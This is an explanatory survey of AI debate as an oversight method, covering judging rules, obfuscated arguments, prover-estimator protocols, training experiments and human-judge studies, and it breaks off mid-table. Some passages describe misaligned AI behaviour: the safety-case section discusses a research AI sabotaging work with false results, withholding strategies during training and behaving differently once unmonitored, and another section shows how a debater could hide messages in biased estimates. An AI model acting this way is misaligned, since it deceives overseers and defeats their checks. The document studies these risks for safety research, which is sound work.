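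The average error of 1/2 arises when the question is whether an odd number of aspects have the value 1 (exclusive-or). If each aspect is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the judge stays at even odds until she has seen all of them, because the last one can always reverse the answer. With *N* + 1 aspects, either debater can prevent her from seeing them all. Both debaters then do best by answering 1/2, although the truth is always 0 or 1.

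If the judge expects few 1s, she changes her mind every time she sees one. Suppose there are ten aspects, and she gives each a 1 percent chance of being 1, but all ten are 1. She starts with a 9 percent probability that the number of 1s is odd. After the debaters reveal one aspect, her probability rises to 92 percent. After two it falls to 7 percent, and after three it rises to 93 percent. She is confident at every point, and whoever speaks last can determine which side she favors.

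A dishonest debater can also use up his opponent's turns by revealing an aspect that looks like a fatal problem. The honest debater then has to use a turn to reveal another aspect that resolves it, and some objections may take several turns to answer. In a ten-round debate, five objections that each take two turns to answer leave the honest debater no turns to make his own case.

### Does it matter who speaks last?

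Kovařík and Carey suggest testing a debate by reversing the speaking order. If the judge's estimate changes, it must be wrong in at least one order, by at least half the difference. So if the debaters' scores change greatly, the debate is probably not producing accurate estimates. Speaking last never hurts a debater in the model, but Kovařík and Carey note that the first speaker in a real debate may have an advantage because he can frame the question.

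Passing this test proves little. In the exclusive-or debate with evenly likely aspects, the judge ends at 1/2 in either order and is always wrong by 1/2. The order also makes no difference when the aspects are independent pieces of evidence, such as the answers of different people to a questionnaire. Here Kovařík and Carey assume that the question has a yes-or-no answer, and that once we know the answer, one piece of evidence tells us nothing about the others. Each piece then multiplies the judge's odds by a fixed factor, which is the same as adding to the logarithm of the odds:

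final log-odds = initial log-odds + strength of the evidence shown for yes − strength of the evidence shown for no

Each debater shows his *N* strongest pieces, and both have the same single best answer. The judge's error is the difference between the evidence that the two sides had no time to show.

This difference can be large. Suppose the odds start even, ten pieces of evidence each double the odds of yes, and three pieces each divide them by four. All the evidence together makes the odds 1,024/64, or 16 to 1, so the probability of yes is 94 percent. But if each debater can show only three pieces, the odds are 8/64, and the judge's probability of yes is 11 percent. Raising the limit to six makes the odds even, and the judge reaches 94 percent only when the limit is at least ten. The limit helps the side with a few strong pieces of evidence.

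The judge needs less time if most aspects matter very little. Kovařík and Carey also consider arguments that reveal an aspect one binary digit at a time. Suppose the first aspect can change the answer by at most 1/2, the second by 1/4, the third by 1/8, and so on. A debater who reveals the digits in a suitable order can bring the judge within 1/16 of the truth in 21 rounds, whatever the opponent does.

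### The five-aspect problem with a face-value judge

The judge in feature debate takes the evidence at face value, like the television producer, and we can use the five-aspect problem to measure how much accuracy is lost as a result. Neither paper makes this comparison, but the calculation is short.

Suppose each debater shows one aspect in his favor, and the judge then picks the side she thinks more likely to deserve to win. In 30 of the 32 states, both debaters have something to show, so she sees one aspect on each side and tosses a coin. In the other two states, all five aspects favor the same debater and she decides correctly. She therefore makes 15 expected mistakes across the 32 states. The best sequential rule, which Glazer and Rubinstein found and which also allows two arguments in total, results in three.

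The judge would have made 16 mistakes if she had tossed a coin in every state, and only ten if she had checked aspect 1 herself and decided on that alone. The debaters' choices cancel each other out so completely that she learns less from the two aspects they reveal than she would from checking one herself.

Giving them more time helps, but she has to hear a lot more to match the designed rule:

| Arguments per debater | How the judge decides | Expected mistakes |
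|---|---|---|
| 1 | At face value | 15 |
| 1 | Best sequential rule | 3 |
| 2 | At face value | 10 |
| 3 | At face value | 0 |

If each debater can make only two arguments, the judge can't distinguish a debater with three aspects in his favor from one with two, so she tosses a coin in all 20 states where the aspects split three to two.

A suspicious judge can make as many mistakes as a naive one. If she tosses a coin whatever the debaters show, they have no reason to prefer one argument to another. Suppose each therefore picks an aspect in his favor at random. A judge who knows this still has no reason to favor either side, because their situations are symmetric. She is right to give them even odds, but she still makes 15 mistakes. To learn from what debater 2 leaves out, she needs a rule that favors some replies over others.

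Kovařík and Carey's general framework allows such a rule, because the designer can choose how the debaters' rewards depend on what they say and on what the judge checks. Feature debate is the special case in which the rewards follow from the judge's face-value estimate.

### Rewarding the side with more to choose from

The politician in Heckett and Conitzer's minimum-wage example faces the same difficulty. If she takes the cases at face value, four from the side that has 32 look the same as four from the side that has 8, so she decides wrongly half the time. The random ranking of selections reduces her error rate to about 0.2 percent.

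Highlighting some selections and letting them beat all the others works even better. For this example, Heckett and Conitzer highlight each selection with a probability of about 0.0045, separately for each economist. About three times in four, none of the weaker side's 70 selections is highlighted, while the stronger side has about 162 highlighted selections to choose from.

A coin toss settles each contest between highlighted selections. If the weaker side has *y* highlighted selections, each of the stronger side's beats all of them with probability 1/2^*y*. If the stronger side has *x* highlighted selections, the chance that none of these beats all *y* is (1 − 1/2^*y*)^*x*. With *x* = 162, this chance is less than 1 percent even for *y* = 5. It is about 8 percent for *y* = 6, but the weaker side has exactly six highlighted selections less than once in a million times.

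Heckett and Conitzer prove that the politician can reduce her chance of a mistake to at most 0.000035. This bound is cautious, since averaging the formula above over the possible values of *x* and *y* gives about two in ten million.

She can also do quite well with a much simpler rule that the paper does not discuss. She puts her list of 200 historical periods in a random order, and each economist shows four cases. The economist whose lowest-ranked case ranks higher wins. Each economist then does best to show his four highest-ranked cases, whatever the other has. The weaker side wins only if it has at least four of the seven highest-ranked cases among the 40 relevant ones, which happens with a probability of about 2 percent.

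| What each economist shows | How the politician decides | Chance of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Four cases | At face value | 50% |
| One case | Higher-ranked case wins | 20% |
| Four cases | Compares each side's lowest-ranked case | 2% |
| Four cases | Random ranking of all selections | 0.2% |
| Four cases | Highlighted selections | at most 0.0035% |

A ranked list of 200 periods therefore gives her most of the benefit. Heckett and Conitzer mention an even simpler criterion, which is to give more weight to cases from countries with seven-letter names.

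### When debaters can't see each other's options

To use the highlighted selections well, an economist has to know which ones his opponent could submit. Two copies of the same AI system might come close to this, since each could work out what it would do in the other's place, but two different systems might not.

Heckett and Conitzer show that extra evidence can be a disadvantage when a side can't see which arguments its opponent has. Suppose there are three possible arguments, rock, paper and scissors. In each state, the side that should lose has one of them, and the side that should win has only the one that beats it. A judge who applies the rules of the game never makes a mistake. Now suppose the side that should win has all three arguments. It still always wins if it can see which one its opponent has, but otherwise it has to guess, and the judge is wrong at least one time in six under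 any rule.

The same reasoning gives a more general limit on the judge's accuracy. Suppose the deserving side can make all *m* possible arguments and the other side can make only *n* of them, chosen at random. The weaker debater can plan as if he had all *m* and make the argument he planned whenever he has it, which happens with probability *n*/*m*. If both debaters had all *m*, their chances of winning would add up to 1. Each is equally likely to be the weaker side, so the judge is wrong with probability at least *n*/(2*m*). Ranking the options at random gives an error probability of *n*/(*m* + *n*), which is less than twice this minimum, so the judge can't do much better in debates of this kind.

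When debaters argue at the same time, they may have to guess, which made the judge less accurate in the five-aspect problem but can make her more accurate in others. Suppose the three-argument game applies 90 percent of the time, with one argument per side. In the other 10 percent, the deserving side has all three arguments, and his opponent has these and a fourth. The judge can use the rules of rock-paper-scissors and toss a coin whenever someone makes the fourth argument. She is then wrong in half of the latter cases, or 5 percent of the time overall. Heckett and Conitzer prove that if she uses a rule under which the debaters never need to guess, she is wrong at least 10 percent of the time.

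### Does the truth have more arguments?

Heckett and Conitzer expect the right side to have "more and better arguments" in general, but their low error rates depend only on that side having more arguments. The random ranking of selections is wrong 15 percent of the time if the cases split 24 to 16, and 29 percent of the time if they split 22 to 18.

The cases also have to be genuine. In the example, the politician checks all eight, and an economist who submits a case that doesn't support him loses at once. If the weaker side could pass off half of its opponent's 32 cases as its own, it would have 24 cases to choose from, and the error of the random ranking would rise from 0.2 percent to 23 percent.

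For some questions, the wrong side has more evidence to show. If a proof has 100 steps and one is wrong, its defender can point to 99 correct steps, while the critic can point to only one error. Suppose the judge lets each side show one step, ranks the steps at random, and sides with whoever shows the higher-ranked step. She would then side with the defender 99 percent of the time. She should side with the critic whenever he shows an error. Heckett and Conitzer's general model allows such a rule, but their error bounds are for debates in which the two sides look alike to the judge beforehand.

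The case for AI debate usually rests on a different premise. OpenAI claims that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, the critic needs only one good objection, no matter how many correct steps the defender can show. Evidence that the truth usually has more supporting facts would not establish OpenAI's claim, and a judge who relies on refutation does not need such evidence.

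The rules also differ in how much the judge must know beforehand. With the random ranking, she needs to know almost nothing, because the error depends only on how many selections each side can make. With highlighting, she needs a rough idea of the weaker side's number. If she chooses the density for a split of 32 to 8 and the real split is 28 to 12, her chance of a mistake is still at most about 1.2 percent. She needs to know the most in feature debate, which requires correct probabilities for every possible world. Kovařík and Carey warn that with a biased judge, their worst cases could become the norm.

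### Finding and applying the rule

A full description of the politician's rule would be a table with almost 65 million rows and as many columns, or about four quadrillion entries. That is too many to write out, but if the entries are random, a short program could replace the table by computing a random-looking score for any selection. An economist with a computer could quickly score all 35,960 of his own selections. Arguments in ordinary language are harder to enumerate. Heckett and Conitzer leave open how to describe large debates concisely and whether debaters would respond well to a compressed rule.

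*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) discusses two earlier papers that approach this problem from the debaters' side, by Chen and colleagues (2024) and Buzaglo and colleagues (2025). Both treat debate as a game that the same two debaters play repeatedly with fixed payoffs. The debaters can't go through every argument, so they use a procedure that searches for good ones, and the papers give efficient strategies for learning to play well using this procedure. They leave open how the judge should choose the payoffs.

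When the best rule has some structure, finding it can be much harder than using it. In the sequential debate with five aspects, debater 2 has four possible replies to each of five openings, and the judge has to decide which replies win. There are 16⁵ possible rules, about a million, and a computer can check them one by one. With seven aspects, there are more than four trillion. With the 21 aspects that Chevaleyre and Maudet used in their one-speaker experiments, the number of rules has 127 digits.

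A cleverer search might avoid checking every rule, but Heckett and Conitzer's proof of NP-completeness suggests that no method is fast for all debates. They start from the same kind of problem that a liar faces when he searches a codex, which is to choose true or false for every variable so that a list of conditions, such as "A is true or B is false", all hold. They turn this into a debate as follows:

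| State | Who should win | What debater 1 can argue | What debater 2 can argue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for each variable | Debater 1 | That the variable is true, or that it is false | Any condition, paired with this variable |
| One for each condition | Debater 2 | Any value of a variable that goes against the condition | This condition, paired with any variable in it |

To be right in every state, the judge must choose a winning value for each variable so that every condition is satisfied by at least one of them. Finding an error-free rule therefore also solves the original problem. But not every debate is hard. The minimum-wage example is enormous, but the random ranking requires no search.

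Heckett and Conitzer's method treats a longer debate as a choice between complete plans, which creates another difficulty. In the five-aspect debate, a plan for debater 2 specifies a reply to each of the five openings. The judge hears only one opening and one reply, so she can't give different results to two plans that differ only in replies debater 2 never had to make. The general model assumes she can assign any result to any pair of plans, and Heckett and Conitzer leave open whether their error bounds still hold when she can't.

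A human judge may also not keep to a rule that ignores how convincing the arguments sound. The experiment in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) keeps the debaters' evidence and conclusions fixed and varies only their presentation style. Under any of the rules in this section, style should not affect who wins.

### Other questions about the debate record

Much of the 2026 theoretical work on AI debate concerns what judges learn from debates or how much they must read, and takes the rule for choosing a winner as given. For example, *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* studies how a learner can recover a true rule for answering questions from debates about individual cases.

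Even when the verdict is correct, debaters may have considerable choice in how they argue. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater with several winning arguments can use the choice between them to influence what the judge believes about other matters. Glazer and Rubinstein's three-mistake rule allows some choice. If aspects 1 to 4 favor debater 1, he can win by opening with either 1 or 3. Highlighting allows much more. When the weaker economist has no highlighted selection, the other can win with any of about 162, and his choice can carry seven bits of information about something else. A ranking allows less choice when the debaters can't see each other's options, because anyone who doesn't show his highest-ranked selection risks losing.

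Holland and colleagues study a debate in which one debater estimates the probability of each step in a computation and the other can challenge any estimate. The judge has to tolerate small errors, so the first debater can bias his estimates slightly without affecting his chance of winning. He can use these biases to reveal information about a hidden, unrelated fact, and the amount he reveals can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose checking several rounds together for a persistent bias, which makes the hidden message harder to send but gives the judge more work.

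Other theorists limit how much of a debate the judge reads. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) let debaters produce a record far longer than the judge could check in full, and ask how many bits of it she must inspect to decide correctly. They find that even for very complex problems, this number grows only logarithmically with the size of the input. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a protocol in which an honest debater can win if he can break the question into parts without making the answer too sensitive to errors in them. Glazer and Rubinstein fix the number of arguments and minimize mistakes, whereas Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the right decision and minimize what the judge must read.

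## AI debates over arguments too long to check

In the debate over three claims, debater 2 refutes one with a single fact that the judge can check herself. In a dispute about a research project or a large computer program, most claims are too complicated for her to check. In OpenAI's proposal, debater 1 therefore breaks the disputed claim into smaller ones, and debater 2 disputes one of these. They repeat this until the disputed claim is simple enough for the judge to settle.

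### Down to one disputed step

OpenAI illustrates this with counting prime numbers. Suppose debater 1 claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are only six. He has to say how many lie in each half of the range. If his total is wrong, at least one of these two numbers must be wrong too, and debater 2 picks the half with the wrong number. Debater 1 then has to split that half, and so on:

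| Range | Debater 1 claims | True numbers | Debater 2 disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 4 primes in 1–8 and 3 in 9–16 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9 to 16 | 1 prime in 9–12 and 2 in 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 13 to 16 | 1 prime in 13–14 and 1 in 15–16 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 15 to 16 | 15 is prime and 16 is not | neither is prime | 15 |

The judge checks that each pair of numbers adds up, then tests whether 15 is prime. It isn't, so debater 2 wins. With a billion numbers, the debate would take about 30 rounds, and the judge would still test only one number. If debater 1 had given the right total, he could have given the right numbers in every round, and debater 2 would have had no error to point out.

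The judge may feel sure and then change her mind after the next statement, so the debate should end only when one debater no longer expects to sway her. In another of OpenAI's examples, one debater recommends Alaska for a vacation and the other recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. The first debater points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the other replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the first debater switches to Hawaii halfway through, he loses because he has stopped defending Alaska against Bali.

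### What perfect debaters could settle

A small game shows why this method is powerful. The first player moves, the second player replies, and the first player moves again. Each move is either left or right. Suppose debater 1 claims that the first player can force a win.

| First player opens | Second player replies | First player can then win with |
|---|---|---|
| left | left | right |
| left | right | neither move |
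| right | left | left |
| right | right | right |

If the first player opens with right, he has a winning move after either reply, so the claim is true. To prove this without an opponent, debater 1 would have to show the judge a winning move for every possible reply. That is easy here, but in a game of 40 moves, the second player can choose his 20 moves in more than a million ways. In a debate, the two debaters play the game against each other, and the judge follows 40 moves and checks who has won.

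A judge works in polynomial time if the number of steps she needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with memory that grows no faster than such a power, even if the calculation takes exponentially long. Any question in PSPACE can be turned into a game like the one above, with a polynomial number of moves. OpenAI therefore concludes that for every such question, some polynomial-time judge always decides correctly if the debaters play optimally. A single speaker who gives such a judge a proof short enough to check can settle only the questions in NP, which most computer scientists believe is a much smaller class.

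OpenAI calls these results analogies and does not expect real AI systems to answer every question in PSPACE. The theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, so debater 2 always knows where the lie is. Glazer and Rubinstein's debaters have the same advantage because they know every aspect.

With such debaters, the judge needs to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues let debater 1 write down the result of each elementary step of a calculation, and debater 2 point to one that does not follow. If there are *s* steps, the judge reads about log₂ *s* bits to locate the alleged error and three more for that step's result and its two inputs. For a million steps, the total is about 23 bits.

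### When nobody can find the error

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on people trying this kind of debate on physics questions. Dishonest debaters found several tricks, most of which better rules could prevent. For example, a debater might make an ambiguous claim and later choose whichever meaning helped. The remedy was cross-examination, which lets the opponent question a saved copy of the debater who made the claim. The copy has no record of which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't adapt its answer.

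They had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument has many steps, only a few of which are wrong. Both debaters know that its conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong.

Barnes and Christiano give the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Standard tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. The dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but to say which, he would have to know something about the factors, and finding them is extremely hard. The dishonest debater can keep splitting the ranges in the same way. Barnes and Christiano think the honest debater could probably win this particular debate by convincing the judge that factoring is much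 harder than testing for primality. They say the dishonest arguments in the physics debates were harder to tell apart from honest ones.

They also describe how to construct such arguments. The dishonest debater picks a related claim that is probably true if his answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if his answer is wrong. He argues for this claim, says that it supports his answer, and repeats the procedure many times. Eventually, he is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost any conclusion.

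Checking random steps doesn't help much. Suppose an argument has a million steps, all of which must be correct, and one is false. If the judge checks 100 steps at random, she has a one-in-10,000 chance of finding the error. A debate that halves the argument each time takes 20 rounds, but if debater 2 has to guess which half contains the error, he reaches it only about one time in a million. The judge's chances depend on how many steps are false:

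| Share of false steps | Chance that 100 random checks find one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% |
| 1 in 10 | more than 99.9% |

Finding no error tells her almost nothing either. If she starts out thinking the million-step argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one false step, after checking 100 steps and finding them all correct she should still give it a 49.9975 percent chance of containing a false step.

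The judge also can't trust a debater who says that there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. She can't reject long arguments either, because honest arguments in the physics debates were long too. Two of them had reached 20 to 30 claims when only partly worked out, and the judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident about a single claim to favor the honest side at the end.

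Glazer and Rubinstein's models leave out the problem of arguments too long to check, because a debater who knows that his opponent should lose also knows which of the opponent's claims are false. Suppose debater 2 knows the right outcome but not the individual aspects that determine it. He is then no more useful than a judge who checks one claim at random. If debater 1 makes 11 claims and one is false, debater 2 has a one-in-11 chance of refuting it.

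Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters have limited computing power, the judge can trust only arguments that are small or robust enough for a random search to find any flaw. Debate between polynomial-time systems would then settle only questions in the complexity class MA, where one party can write out a proof and a judge can check it in polynomial time with a small chance of error. A single speaker could also settle all of these questions.

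An honest expert may also be unable to write such a proof. He may reach the right answer through experience and concepts that a layperson lacks, and his intuitions may not help him find errors in an argument whose steps the layperson understands.

### Writing out the whole argument

One way to avoid obfuscated arguments is to make debater 1 write down every step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, assume the debaters are following a known procedure, such as a set of written instructions. Some steps are mechanical, while others require human judgment. Debater 1 writes out the complete record, debater 2 points to a mistake, and the judge checks only that step.

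This is the three-claim debate on a larger scale. Debater 2 can repeat every step himself, so he doesn't have to guess where the error is. The honest debater can win against an opponent with unlimited computing power while using only a little more computation than the procedure itself. The judge consults a human a fixed number of times, however long the record is.

People may disagree about individual steps, so the protocol also allows for uncertain judgments. Suppose a system is reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn, and it leaves out one study because of a methodological flaw. Debater 1 estimates that three quarters of people would agree that the study is flawed. If debater 2 disputes the estimate, the judge asks human raters. Debater 1 wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

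Small errors in these estimates could add up over a long procedure. The theorem therefore requires that if the probability of each human judgment changes by no more than δ, the probability of the final answer changes by less than *K*δ. The honest debater then wins at least 60 percent of the time, and repeating the debate improves his chances. The number of human judgments needed grows with *K*², but not with the length of the procedure.

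The number of judgments is fixed but can still be very large. With *K* = 1, the paper's protocol requires about 20 million judgments of the disputed step, although a computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants.

The theorem has two demanding assumptions. The debaters must accurately predict human judgment on any step, and a full record that a person could check must be short enough to write down. A powerful AI system might reach an answer quickly by a method people can't follow. As *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, a version of the argument that people can judge may be far too long for the system to produce. The protocol greatly reduces how much of the argument the human has to check, but the debaters still have to work through all of it.

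### Making the prover find the mistake

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to breaking claims into smaller ones, but they no longer ask debater 2 to find the error. Debater 1 becomes the prover and debater 2 the estimator. The debate works as follows:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
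2. The prover breaks the question into several sub-claims. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims.
3. The prover picks one sub-claim and says whether its estimated probability is too high, too low or about right. They then break down that sub-claim in the same way.
4. At the end, the judge decides whether the last claim is true.

In each round, the rules compare the estimator's probability for the current claim with the probability implied by his estimates for its parts. If the two differ and the prover has correctly said which is higher, the prover gains and the estimator loses the same amount. If the prover has named the wrong one, he loses.

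Suppose the prover defends a false claim with ten sub-claims that must all be true. Exactly one is false, and nobody knows which. The estimator can give each sub-claim a 90 percent chance of being true, which is consistent with rejecting the main claim. Whichever sub-claim the prover picks is probably true, in which case the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover breaks that sub-claim into ten parts and again can't locate the error, the estimator can give each part a 99 percent chance. The prover gains very little because it can't show where the estimator is badly wrong.

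In the primality example, the honest debater had to know where the error was, but here he can admit that he doesn't know. As in Shin's model of the disputed debt, the burden of proof falls on the party who should have the evidence. The prover ought to know why his own argument is right, so he loses if neither side can find a mistake in the estimates.

But a dishonest estimator can use the same trick against an honest prover by saying that exactly one of ten sub-claims is false when all are true. Its estimate for each is again off by only ten percentage points. The theorem prevents this by requiring a stable argument. The breakdown of a claim is ρ-stable if, whenever the answer to each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the answer to the main claim is wrong with probability at most ρε. This must hold even if the errors tend to occur together.

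For simple claims, we can find the smallest possible ρ by dividing the number of supporting sub-claims by the number of errors needed to reverse the answer:

| Claim | Errors needed to reverse it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| All ten steps of a proof are correct | 1 | 10 |
| 50 of 99 studies support a drug, where a majority is enough | 1 | 50 |
| 66 of 99 studies support it | 17 | 3.9 |
| 90 of 99 studies support it | 41 | 2.2 |

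Suppose ρ is 4 and the estimator assigns a true claim a probability of zero. To stay consistent, he must be at least 25 percentage points off on one of its parts, and at least 6.25 points off on some part of that part. His error can shrink by at most a factor of four per round, and the protocol quadruples the rewards each round. The prover therefore earns more by exposing the error than the estimator gained by making it. But if each claim depends on ten necessary steps, the error can shrink by a factor of ten per round, so a dishonest estimator can receive only a small penalty.

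The close states of the five-aspect model are fragile in the same way, but Glazer and Rubinstein's judge can still decide them correctly when debater 2 knows which claim to refute. Prover-estimator debate does not assume that a debater knows this, and it may reject a true claim if the only available argument is fragile.

### What prover-estimator debate guarantees

The main theorem has two parts. An honest prover that can answer every sub-claim and has a stable argument can secure a certain average score against any estimator. The more wrong answers a dishonest prover gives, the lower its average score against a good enough estimator. The second part doesn't require stability, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that an unstable argument makes the protocol less useful but not less safe.

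The estimator needs more computing power than the prover. The upper limit on the estimator's extra work includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of sub-claims in each round. This factor is 512 for three sub-claims and more than a billion for ten, so the prover can use only a few sub-claims at a time.

A further theorem concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player, here the prover, chooses a strategy first and the other chooses the best response to it. Suppose ρ is 4 and the debaters break down the claim to a depth of three. If the prover can answer every sub-claim and his argument is stable on all but about four questions in 100,000, he answers more than 95 percent of questions correctly in any such equilibrium. The result still holds if the debaters fall short of their best possible scores by up to about 0.00004, compared with the roughly 0.004 that an honest prover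 earns.

The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem. That version defined stability using conditional probabilities, while the corrected version of July 2026 uses the overall probability of an error in each sub-claim.

### Catching a lie by sampling

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, by several of the same researchers, gives a simpler protocol for the same kinds of questions. Debater 1 breaks his claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Debater 2 can win immediately by showing that it would take too few errors to reverse the conclusion. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument.

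Suppose debater 1 says that 66 of 99 papers support his claim, when the true number is at most 49. At least 17 of the 66 must be lies, so debater 2 has about a one-in-four chance of finding one by picking at random, even if he knows nothing about the papers beforehand. If debater 1 claims only 50 supporting papers, there may be just one lie among them, but debater 2 can object that the claim is too sensitive.

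If an argument has three levels of sub-claims, and each claim rests on 99 claims in the level below, the bottom level has about 970,000 claims. When ρ is 4, one debate has at least a one-in-64 chance of catching a liar, so about 290 debates would catch him 99 percent of the time. An honest debater 1 can win all of them if his argument is stable enough.

This protocol gives stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. It works on every question, not just on average, and honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning each debater does best by being honest whatever the other does.

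The paper also proves that a protocol can't do much better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers. If the best available argument has depth *d* and a stability of ρ at each step, finding a false sub-claim takes on the order of ρ^*d* queries, including those the debaters make. For an argument that splits into two necessary halves 20 times, this is about a million queries. Barnes and Christiano reached a similar conclusion in 2020 from experience with human debates and informal reasoning. Later theory has shown how to judge robust arguments efficiently, but fragile ones remain difficult.

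If debater 2 finds lies by sampling, the judge may be able to do the sampling herself. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, study a single AI system that tries to convince a judge that it has carried out a procedure correctly. They doubt that two debaters would be equally able and that one of them would be truthful. Their judge can rely on one speaker if the answer stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the human judgments are wrong. In one of their protocols, she needs to check only on the order of 1/ε judgments. She also has to make sure that the speaker followed the procedure between these judgments, which requires cryptographic techniques.

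This fits Glazer and Rubinstein's hiring example, where one call doesn't help against a lone speaker because a single lie can reverse the answer. But if a worker needs 50 good jobs out of 99 and claims 66, one random call has a reasonable chance of exposing him if he doesn't deserve the post.

Chen and colleagues require the procedure to be fixed at the start, whereas debaters can decide how to break down a claim as they go. They also cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-speaker protocol works for every procedure that relies on outside judgments. If the answer depends on all those judgments being correct, the judge has to check every one.

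### Training models to play the game

The proof for prover-estimator debate shows that a good estimator exists, but not how to find one. It constructs one by repeatedly correcting an estimator's probabilities, using the true answers each time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody could run this construction in practice. Developers would instead have to train the debaters and hope they reached an equilibrium.

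Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried this with small language models on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. The prover had to defend an answer by breaking it into sub-claims, and the estimator assigned each one a probability. At the end of each debate, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 stood in for the human judge, checking the last claim several times and taking a majority vote.

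The main experiments used two copies of the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. Guan and Hou trained them for up to 100 rounds, with three debates for each question in a batch. They updated the estimator in every round to make its probabilities more accurate. They updated the prover every fifth round with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behavior. They also tried models with three billion and eight billion parameters.

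The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it behaved much like the original model. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave each a probability near 50 percent. The larger models did not learn reliably either. Training the largest for 120 rounds took four days.

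Guan and Hou argue that the problem is structural, because a game can have a good equilibrium that ordinary training does not reach. That is possible, but their experiment can't rule out simpler explanations, such as the small models, the short debates, and the judge's noisy verdicts. The prover barely changed, so the results give little support to the paper's claim that the debaters learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses. They did not test obfuscated arguments or report the accuracy of the final answers.

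The training also differed from the original game, in which the estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Guan and Hou trained the estimator only to predict the judge's verdicts. They suggest making the verdicts reliable and training the estimator on clear sub-claims before training both models together. Their results still show that a developer can't assume the theorem's conditions hold just because the debate follows its rules.

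### From winning debates to safe behavior

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Marie Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute ask what else a developer would have to show. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs concerns an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. It rests on four claims:

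1. Training has made the system good at the debate game.
2. A system that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. The system will not become much less honest once the company is using it.
4. The company can tolerate some mistakes.

Glazer and Rubinstein assume the first claim when they let their debaters play without error. The claim was clearly false of Guan and Hou's models. It might be false of a more capable system for a different reason, since the system could avoid trying certain strategies during training to keep them from being reinforced.

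The prover's score may help a developer judge whether training has worked. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say it should fall below a known level if the prover often gives wrong answers or can't support the right ones. But this is true only if the estimator is playing well, because a dishonest prover could earn a high score against a weak one. The developer would therefore need separate evidence that no better estimator was attainable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, and Guan and Hou's training schedule followed this recommendation. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* suggests that a game in which honesty is a dominant strategy might be easier to train, but does not test this.

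The theorems mainly support the second claim, and only when the question has suitable arguments and the judges' answers are reliable. They provide little support for the third, because a system can change its behavior when it no longer expects a debate. Buhl and colleagues therefore propose continuing to train the system while it is in use.

The fourth claim matters because prover-estimator debate allows some wrong answers even in equilibrium. A system that is right 95 percent of the time will make about 50 mistakes in 1,000 answers. That error rate may be acceptable if each answer contributes only slightly to a research project and people can correct errors later, but it would not be if one false answer could cause serious harm, especially if the system could choose which answers to get wrong.

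## Experiments with human and AI judges

Researchers who test AI debate usually set the procedural rule but leave the persuasion rule to the judge. They decide who speaks, how often and at what length, and the judge picks whichever side she finds more convincing. Their experiments therefore show whether an opponent helps a judge who relies on her own reading of the arguments, but not how well she could do with the best persuasion rule.

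Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge can question it. In most studies, the consultant must defend the right answer half the time and a wrong one the other half. Consultancy is the closest match to Glazer and Rubinstein's single speaker, although the consultant can say anything and the judge has no fixed rule for when to believe it.

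### Two debaters or one consultant

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues asked 68 people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half the judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were skeptical. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and could cite reference documents. The judges could ask questions, and gave an answer both before and after the three rounds of argument. The study covered 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

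*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used less familiar questions, such as how US policy in the 1970s affected supersonic passenger flights. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated in three turns of up to 100 words each. They had no answer key or source text, so their advantage over the judges was in general knowledge and skill. Each person judged only one question, and the published percentages are consistent with groups of 92 for debate and 80 for consultancy.

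| Study | Condition | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
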